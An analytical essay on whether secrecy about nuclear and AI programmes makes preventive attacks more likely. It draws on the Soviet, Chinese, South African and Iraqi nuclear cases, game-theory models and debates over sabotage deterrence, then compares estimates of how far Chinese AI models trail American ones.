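Secrecy may protect a weapons programme by making the bomb look further away than it is. Soviet secrecy worked this way, since the Americans thought they had about four more years before a Soviet bomb. The evidence from China is mixed. American interest in an attack grew in 1963 as estimates brought a Chinese test closer, as this theory predicts, but the United States did not attack when a test was near in 1964. The approaching deadline seems to have made officials consider force without making an attack any less dangerous.

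Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. This is probably because a rival that trusts its monitoring can wait, so it may tolerate an early programme that it would otherwise have bombed or bargained away. Starting a programme then becomes less dangerous. The state could let its rival watch the early work and hide only the last steps.

### South Africa's six bombs

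South Africa hid its finished bombs more successfully than its ability to build them. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under Western pressure. It later built six bombs using a simple uranium design that did not need a full test.

South Africa's government planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear bombs. If Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa threatened the country, it would first tell Western governments in private. If that brought no help, it would reveal the bombs publicly or test one. The plan was mainly meant to draw the United States into a crisis, and it depended on the government being able to choose who learned the secret and when.

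Some evidence suggests that South Africa was at risk of attack early on. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, later said that Soviet officials had suggested a strike on the country's enrichment plant to the United States in 1976, and that Washington refused. His account is hard to check. If it is right, secrecy had already failed to hide the plant, which survived because the United States would not cooperate.

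South Africa had no neighbouring enemy that could destroy its weapons programme, and the Soviet Union was far away. Secrecy probably did more to help it avoid further sanctions than to prevent an attack. The government dismantled its weapons around 1990, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993, after the Cold War had ended and Cuban troops had left Angola.

### Why Saddam Hussein kept his enemies guessing

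After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. When American-led forces invaded in 2003, they found no significant stocks. Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country and questioned its former leaders. He concluded that Saddam Hussein had chosen not to possess militarily significant amounts of these weapons between the two wars (PBS, 2004). The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reports that Saddam destroyed his stockpiles because he feared that inspectors would find them.

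*Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, found that Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions to end but also wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. Complete openness would have helped to end the sanctions but endangered that ability.

According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer testified that Saddam also credited chemical weapons with preventing defeat in the war against Iran in the 1980s. Saddam thought his chemical and biological weapons had then deterred the United States from overthrowing him after the Gulf War. After he lost the weapons, he tried to keep some of their deterrent effect.

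The broadcaster RFE/RL reported Duelfer's finding that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons mainly to deter Iran, not to threaten the United States. All senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their country's principal enemy, according to a passage of Duelfer's report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*. Many of Saddam's own senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds that the truth would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world.

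Unlike South Africa, Iraq could not choose who learned what inspectors found. They reported to the United Nations, so an inspection thorough enough to convince the United States that Iraq had disarmed would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weak. Incomplete cooperation might leave Iran unsure, but the United States treated it as evidence of hidden weapons. We don't know whether the doubt deterred Iran, which had its own reasons to avoid another long war, but it certainly helped the American government argue for an invasion.

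Saddam misjudged this second risk. Jelnov and colleagues say he did not expect ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq and thought his regime would survive any conflict. This may partly explain why he faced the world's strongest army in March 2003 without the weapons he considered essential to his survival, a puzzle raised in The Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam*. If he expected something short of a full invasion, Iran may have looked like the greater danger until very late.

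Even full cooperation might not have prevented the war. Saddam's regime had avoided keeping written records, which made it harder to show what had become of the old stocks. The American case also went beyond existing weapons. In October 2004, after Duelfer had reported, President Bush still defended the war on the ground that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to produce them. Even if inspectors had found no weapons, they could not have confirmed that Iraq would not produce them once sanctions ended.

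### How poor intelligence can lead to a mistaken war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine a weak state that decides whether to make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power. If the strong state can see that decision perfectly, the weak state does not invest, because it knows that investing would bring a preventive attack, and there is peace. If the weak state might escape notice, it is tempted to arm in secret and present the strong state with a finished weapon. The strong state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

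Suppose that a shift in power would do the strong state 10 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 2, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 20%. Before looking, it puts the chance at 30%. If its spies would detect 90% of programmes and they find nothing, its estimate falls to about 4% and it holds back. If they would detect only 20%, finding nothing lowers its estimate to just 26%, and it attacks. Poor intelligence can therefore lead the strong state to attack a weak state that has no programme.

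The 30% depends partly on how good the strong state's intelligence is. A weak state that expects to be caught has less reason to begin, so good intelligence also lowers the strong state's initial suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to Iraq. In Jelnov and colleagues' summary of it, the war happened because Iraq could not commit itself to staying disarmed and the United States could not establish that Iraq was disarmed.

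In this theory, though, the weaker state avoids attack by staying weak. A government that badly wants the weapon may prefer secrecy even if it makes an attack more likely. The Soviet and Chinese governments both took that risk and built their bombs.

### Attacked after a correct report

In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, a weak state can build a bomb in secret, not build one but refuse inspection, or not build one and open its facilities. The strong state cannot see this choice unless the weak state opens up. Its intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a probability that both sides know. If the weak state has not opened its facilities, the strong state then decides whether to attack.

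Some governments would lose so much prestige or security by opening up that they would rather risk an attack. The strong state can't tell whether a refusal comes from such a government or from one with a bomb. The payoffs below come from an example in the paper, with the weak state's payoff listed first.

| | Weak state has built a bomb | Weak state has no bomb and refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|
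| **Strong state attacks** | 0, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| **Strong state does not attack** | 1, 0 | 0.15, 1 |

The strong state's worst result is failing to attack a state that really has a bomb, so it would rather attack an innocent state by mistake. With these numbers, it gains from attacking if it thinks the chance of a bomb is above 53%. The weak state is very eager to build because an undetected bomb is worth far more to it than any other result.

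The next table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens as intelligence improves. In the example, 90% of weak states will never open up, and the rest can do so with little loss.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Weak state builds | Innocent state that refuses inspection is attacked | Innocent state is attacked after a correct "no bomb" report | Overall chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
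| None | 48% | 89% | – | 81% |
| 60% | 57% | 84% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 37.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 9% |

The strong state is most aggressive when it knows least. When reports are 80% accurate, it always attacks after a report of a bomb, and it attacks 37.5% of the time after a correct report of no bomb. At that accuracy, 82% of the states that refuse inspection are building a bomb. A report of no bomb lowers that probability only to 53%, where the strong state is indifferent between attacking and holding back. Attacking some of the time also keeps the weak state from always building.

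When intelligence is 95% accurate, the weak state expects to be caught and rarely builds a bomb. The strong state therefore trusts a report of "no bomb" and hesitates even after a report of a bomb, because a false alarm is quite likely. But slightly better intelligence can also encourage building. As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the strong state relies more on reports of "no bomb", so a bomb that its spies miss is more likely to survive, and the weak state builds more often.

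Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a weak state gains when its enemy spies on it well, and might even want to leak information to it. In their example, the expected payoff of a weak state that never opens up rises modestly, from 0.11 when intelligence is 60% accurate to 0.15 when it is 95% accurate, because the strong state attacks it less often. A leak might have suited Saddam better than an inspection, since he could have tried to inform Washington without informing Tehran, but American officials would have had good reason to suspect a trick.

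The model fits Saddam's refusal better than it fits the invasion. He had no weapons, he saw openness as harmful to him, and the United States attacked. But American intelligence had wrongly reported that he had them, so Iraq is not an example of an attack after a correct report. Jelnov and colleagues say only that Washington might have attacked anyway. The model also assumes that the strong state would rather leave an innocent country alone, so it doesn't apply to a government that wants to remove the regime for other reasons.

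### Does the stronger state want to attack the armed or the unarmed?

These conclusions seem to contradict deterrence by doubt, because in the model by Jelnov and colleagues an attack becomes less likely as the strong state's intelligence about its rival improves. The results differ because the two models give the strong state different aims. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks an unarmed rival and leaves an armed one alone, whereas the strong state in Jelnov and colleagues' model attacks to destroy weapons and regrets the attack if there were none.

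So stronger suspicion that a state has weapons discourages an opportunist from attacking it, but encourages a rival that wants to disarm it. Much depends on whether the suspected weapon can hurt the attacker. Jelnov and colleagues count a programme within a year or two of a bomb as a bomb, and they assume that the strong state can destroy either one. A state can't retaliate with a half-built weapon. A weak state may therefore want its rival to wonder whether it already has a usable bomb, but not whether it is about to get one.

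A rival can't always tell these two apart, and a weak state can face both kinds of enemy at once. Saddam feared that Iran would attack if it knew he was disarmed, and the United States invaded believing he was still armed. Each theory fits one side of his position fairly well, but he made the mistake of designing his secrecy to deter Iran, the weaker of the two enemies.

The United States also changed its view of China after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Some officials had wanted to prevent a Chinese bomb by force, but after the test the president tacitly accepted one, although the first device was no threat to American cities. This must be partly because the test ended any hope of keeping China non-nuclear. A weak state is probably in most danger while its rival thinks an attack could still succeed.

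### The cases nobody knows about

Four cases can't show how often secrecy works, because successful secrecy is likely to be missing from the record. Historians know about programmes that ended in a test, a confession, an invasion or an air raid. A state that hid a programme and later abandoned it may have left no public trace. Nobody would count a government as having escaped attack if its enemy never suspected it of having a programme.

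This comparison also omits some failures. Israel bombed Iraq's publicly known Osirak reactor in 1981, and destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007 after finding the site. If Syria replaced South Africa in the comparison, hiding a programme would look much less safe.

Evidence about what the stronger side considered is also uneven. Foster's recollections of Kennedy remained classified until 1994, and Robert Johnson's full study of an attack was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote about it. Bundy had played down the planning in 1988, and many readers would have believed him without the documents. The archives of other governments may contain similar plans that no historian has seen.

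The four states also differed in ways that matter at least as much as secrecy. The Soviet Union and China had huge armies and could have struck American allies or bases. South Africa had no powerful neighbour. Iraq had lost a war in 1991, and more than a decade of sanctions had weakened it. The United States attacked the country that was least able to fight back, and it might have done so even if the other three had been open about their programmes.

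## Would secrecy about AI make a preventive attack more likely?

No government is publicly known to have attacked another country's AI programme to stop it from advancing. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so as part of its wider conflict with the United States. Predictions about preventive attacks on AI therefore rest on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons, and exercises in which people play officials.

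The effect of secrecy depends on which state attacks. If the leader attacks, the trailing state's secrecy hides the target. If the trailing state attacks, the target belongs to the leader, and the trailing state's secrecy mainly hides how desperate it is.

### What would tempt a state to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, ask whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use in the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

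- what kind of shift in power the state expects, including how large it will be
- how well an attack or another preventive step would work
- what that step would cost
- whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

In this framework, a state is most likely to attack if it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks that preventing this by force would be worth the losses.

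The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. According to Clark, people who advise governments may therefore make an attack more likely by convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful.

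After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely. They think a preventive attack is more likely to come from a leader that already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly than from a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. This is a judgement based on the framework, because there are no past attacks to count, and others disagree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme of opinion about the likelihood of preventive conflict.

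A RAND exercise offers some evidence that beliefs about AI affect the advice officials give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise, in which participants recommended a course of action for the US president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support.

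Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That belief also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

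The exercise provides less evidence about secrecy, because every group received the same reports about China. An aggressive response also does not necessarily mean an attack. But participants had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic, and a trailing state that hides its progress makes that judgement harder.

### When the leader is the attacker

A recent American proposal shows how a trailing state's secrecy could affect the risk of a preventive attack. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. He urges the government to study diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes, including strikes on data centres before China has AGI. He also wants US agencies to start working out what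 intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that striking data centres because of how China might use them later would be the height of recklessness.

Chinese secrecy about AI would make it harder for American agencies to rule out a surprise breakthrough, but also harder for them to gather the evidence Stokes has in mind. Whether it would make a preventive attack more likely depends on what China hides.

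If a trailing state hides its computing sites, an attack is less likely to succeed. Attackers seem to care about this, since American planners in 1964 doubted that they could find all of China's nuclear plants. But hiding AI sites is only partly practical, because the trailing state would probably need large ones to catch up.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the attacker to confirm that an attack worked. An attacker that never knew how many sites or copies of a model its rival had can't tell how many are left. It might decide that an attack isn't worth the risk or, once it has attacked, that it has to keep attacking. This argument rests on reasoning alone, though Washington's refusal to believe that Iraq had disarmed is a rough parallel.

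If the trailing state hides its progress, the leader can no longer be sure that its rival is far behind. It may then overestimate the rival, as the United States did with Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons, and Iraq is evidence that such an error can end in an attack. For AI, the argument is still theoretical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reason to expect larger errors, since AI systems can't be counted the way aircraft can, and tests of their abilities are often misleading.

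The leader may also treat concealment as a sign of hostility. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state which protects its AI programme against sabotage, and refuses transparency and negotiation despite warnings, gives its rivals ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. Washington interpreted Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors similarly. But a state might also protect its data centres because it fears an attack, and from outside this looks the same as hostility.

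### What should a trailing state hide?

A simple calculation shows why hiding progress and hiding sites have different effects. Suppose the leader would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival reached a dangerous level of AI, and 15 units from carrying out an attack. The expected gain from attacking is the chance that the rival would otherwise reach that level, times the chance that the attack would stop it, times 100. The leader attacks if this gain exceeds 15.

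The numbers in this example are invented. If the leader can see the rival's progress, it estimates a 10% chance that the rival will succeed when the rival is far behind and a 50% chance when it is close. If the leader can't see the rival's progress, it estimates 30% in both cases. An attack has an 80% chance of working if the rival's sites are visible and a 40% chance if they are hidden.

| What the trailing state hides | Leader's expected gain if the state is far behind | Leader's expected gain if the state is close behind |
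|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 40 |
| Progress only | 24 | 24 |
| Sites only | 4 | 20 |
| Progress and sites | 12 | 12 |

A state that is far behind provokes an attack only if it hides its progress but not its sites. This may usually be the case, because a state can keep a model inside a laboratory far more easily than it can hide a large data centre. A state that is close behind avoids an attack only if it hides both its progress and its sites.

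Small changes in the leader's suspicions can also matter. If hiding itself raised the leader's guess from 30% to 40%, its expected gain from attacking a state that hid everything would rise from 12 to 16, just enough to justify an attack.

If the leader expected to lose 50 instead of 15 by attacking, it would not attack in any of these cases. Between two nuclear powers, the losses may be much higher than that. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block all its missiles. Even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Leaders who accept this have less reason to fear losing the race and more reason to avoid starting a war over it.

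The leader might hope to avoid such a war with a limited or covert attack. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that threats of retaliation are less credible against limited or deniable attacks, and that a victim may not know whom to punish for a covert one. China's nuclear weapons therefore protect it better against open military strikes than against sabotage.

### When the trailing state is the attacker

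Some Americans want to race for superintelligence because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke (2025) argues that this same expectation makes the race dangerous, because a rival government that shares it and puts survival first has a reason to stop the United States by force before the Americans gain that advantage.

Patell and Guest examine how such a government might reason about "trampling", their word for the worst case, in which the United States uses an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. The other government may be unsure whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether Washington would use it this way. If it gives each of these three steps even odds, it would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight. It might also expect any American advantage to be temporary.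 The more of these doubts it has, the less the United States must do to reassure it.

Some of these doubts depend on what the leader keeps secret. A leader that hides how close it is to superintelligence might avoid provoking an attack, or it might make the other government attack early for fear of missing its last chance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly push states towards early or mistaken escalation. Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors already cut corners on safety.

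These views conflict less than they seem to. A government has a reason to wait if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, but a reason to hurry if it is convinced that one is possible and doesn't know when it will arrive.

The trailing state's own secrecy plays a smaller part here, and what follows is reasoning without direct evidence. If the state is secretly close to catching up, it has less reason to attack than the leader assumes. If it is secretly much further behind, it may be close to despair while the leader believes the race is still even. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. The leader might offer the weaker state reassurance if it could see this despair, but otherwise it might carry on as before.

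But openness would not remove the commitment problem, and a decisive AI advantage would make it worse. Patell and Guest explain that even if the penalties for breaking a promise look large today, they may seem trivial to a government once it is overwhelmingly powerful. The officials who made the promise may also leave office or change their aims.

### Can states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

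*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that these fears could produce a form of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if one rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will use force to stop it, with measures ranging from covert sabotage to attacks on data centres and their power supplies. If every state expects this response, each should be deterred from racing ahead alone.

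MAIM's name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead sabotages its rival's project before the project succeeds, so the threat can work even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

MAIM depends on each state seeing what the other is doing. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, a stable version requires transparent AI infrastructure, clear rules for escalation and data centres built away from cities. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and it can't confidently hold back if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that an opaque and heavily protected race would invite panic. On this view, a trailing state's secrecy undermines the arrangement that might otherwise protect it from a leader's bid for dominance.

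Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats and extends objections that he and two RAND colleagues made earlier. He doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block an attack meant to stop it. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to act on ambiguous evidence.

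Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered some of these points. They say that poor intelligence endangers any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also propose a threshold, which they call an intelligence recursion, at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own rather than helping people with it. Some critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

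Their threshold is clear in principle, but satellites can't show whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside a data centre. Inspections would risk exposing other secrets, a common problem that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, attribute to the close mixing of civilian and military AI. Poor intelligence is a problem in any race, but a standing threat to attack could make it worse by giving both sides a reason to act on what little they know.

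Hendrycks and Khoja do accept one kind of ambiguity. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This ambiguity is about a state's response rather than its capabilities, so a trailing state could be fairly open about its models while leaving its rival unsure how it would answer an attack.

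### Is it safer to hide data centres or reveal them?

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with formal promises between governments not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence and greater resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment decides the race. If he is right, the leading state has less reason to fear one hidden breakthrough. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest and no approaching moment of severe disadvantage. But he concedes that governments could act rashly if they came to believe otherwise.

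His version of resilience includes hiding, dispersing and protecting parts of the American AI system. Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, because an attacker gains less when no single site is vital. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI system more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

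Neither side has an example involving AI, though China's experience before its first nuclear test gives some support to dispersal. But a trailing state doesn't have to hide the fact that its programme is dispersed. It could reveal that it has many sites with spare capacity, as China revealed its missile tunnels, and keep only their exact locations secret. An attacker would then know that the programme existed and that one strike was unlikely to destroy it.

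Mazarr's plan also asks the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would be trying to uncover what the other was hiding to protect itself. They might still cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games to study the race and finds that shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke also thinks cooperation is achievable, and calls the race a trust dilemma. To cooperate, each state would need to see that the other was holding back, as in the joint pause that Roussel and colleagues modelled.

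## What does Washington know about Chinese AI, and how has it reacted?

Chinese secrecy may restrain the United States or alarm it, depending partly on how much China hides. Most of China's leading AI developers release open-weight models, which an American government office downloads and tests. Outsiders know far less about the models those companies keep to themselves, the chips they can use and what the Chinese armed forces do with AI. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than they publish, but Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) ranked China's progress towards the most capable models among the biggest unknowns in AI security.

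### Estimates of the gap

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

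In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model was similar overall to an OpenAI model six months older, and similar in hacking ability to an Anthropic model four months older. On 16 July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released the much larger Kimi K3. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only its hacking skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate how many months behind it is. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

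Several groups have made broader comparisons. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It later put open-weight models from any country four months behind closed ones. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, found a longer lag on hacking alone for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

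Other assessments compare scores without estimating the lag in time. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Chinese and American models taking turns at the top of performance rankings. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark. The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might be growing again.

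| Source | Date | Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Stanford AI Index, quoted by Tech Jack Solutions | 2026 | Benchmark scores | "Effectively closed" |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
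| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subjects | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, hacking only | Well behind, no figure in months |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3, personal judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models against the American frontier | 4 months |
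| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by Mint | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% lower score |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Forecast based on several reports | Up to 9 months |

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI treats AI models as students sitting an exam, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

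P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting the results of 35 models on about 15 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance of success.

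CAISI plots the best models from each country by release date and fits a line through each set. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. It can also find the lag by looking for the American model with the nearest score. For V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which works badly if the model is much better at some things than others. Kimi K3, for example, briefly beat every American model in a public ranking of website coding. But in CAISI's 41 tasks on exploiting a browser component, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

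### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement about how far China is behind comes from how people measure the gap. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.9. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, which puts the Chinese model eight months behind. But Epoch AI's rule for comparing the two countries counts from a later date, the last day when the best American model was no more than a point ahead of the Chinese one. By those scores, that day was 17 November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the rule would put GLM-5.1 less than five months behind. Both counts are reasonable. The first measures how long China took to catch up with a given model, while the second measures how long the United States had been past that level when China reached it.

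The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, a range that covers most of the progress American models made between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The errors probably push all the models' scores in the same direction, so the gap between two models is known more precisely than either score, but a difference of one or two months between estimates of the gap means little.

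The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro did about as well on the public science and mathematics tests as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. It was well behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another language, all of which DeepSeek left out of its own report. The mathematics tests are now too easy to separate strong models. GLM-5.2 got 99% on one of them, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8, but it passed 42% of the checks in CAISI's program-rewriting test, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

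Easy tests also help explain Bloomberg's 3%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and the leading Anthropic model scored 83.4. That two-point gap doesn't show how long DeepSeek will need to catch up. In November, Tom's Hardware found a much bigger gap on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. The best Chinese models had trailed by only three points on that index in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. American companies had released stronger models since then, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, which accounted for some of the increase.

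Any estimate also depends on who released a model last. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September. The model itself had not changed. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. The blogger thezvi remarks that China is fewer months behind than it used to be, but that more now happens in each month.

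### Can anyone check CAISI's work?

CAISI's figure for V4 Pro drew criticism because two of the nine tests behind it are closed to the public. One commenter on the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model to public tests, but also offered the less charitable reading that the American government finds American models do best on tests nobody else can run. The Russian website takoekino.pro claimed in *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) that the gap was largest on the two closed tests.

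That claim is wrong. The largest gap, 39 percentage points, was on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks. One of the closed tests, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to a private foundation, so the government controls only PortBench, the program-rewriting test. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. Keeping some tests closed makes sense because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

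Still, the two closed tests make up about 30% of the result if we count just the nine tests CAISI ran on V4 Pro. Their share is this large because CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only current test of abstract reasoning. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two months later lists no test of abstract reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six may come from the change in tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

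The critics also have reason to question CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that Artificial Analysis found a fairly steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is part of his department, so it has a reason to find a large American lead. But most independent estimates for the first half of 2026 put the lead at four to seven months, not very far from CAISI's estimates of six and eight.

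### What Washington can see

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran the model on servers it rented. It did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai never saw the test questions. Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited CAISI and UK AISI to a selection of tests. Their overall rating of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, so it has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

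The leading American models, by contrast, are closed. CAISI could test some of them with their outer safeguards switched off, but a Chinese government tester would have to use the public version or rely on spies. So for released models, the trailing state is more open than the leader, which was never the case with the Soviet Union.

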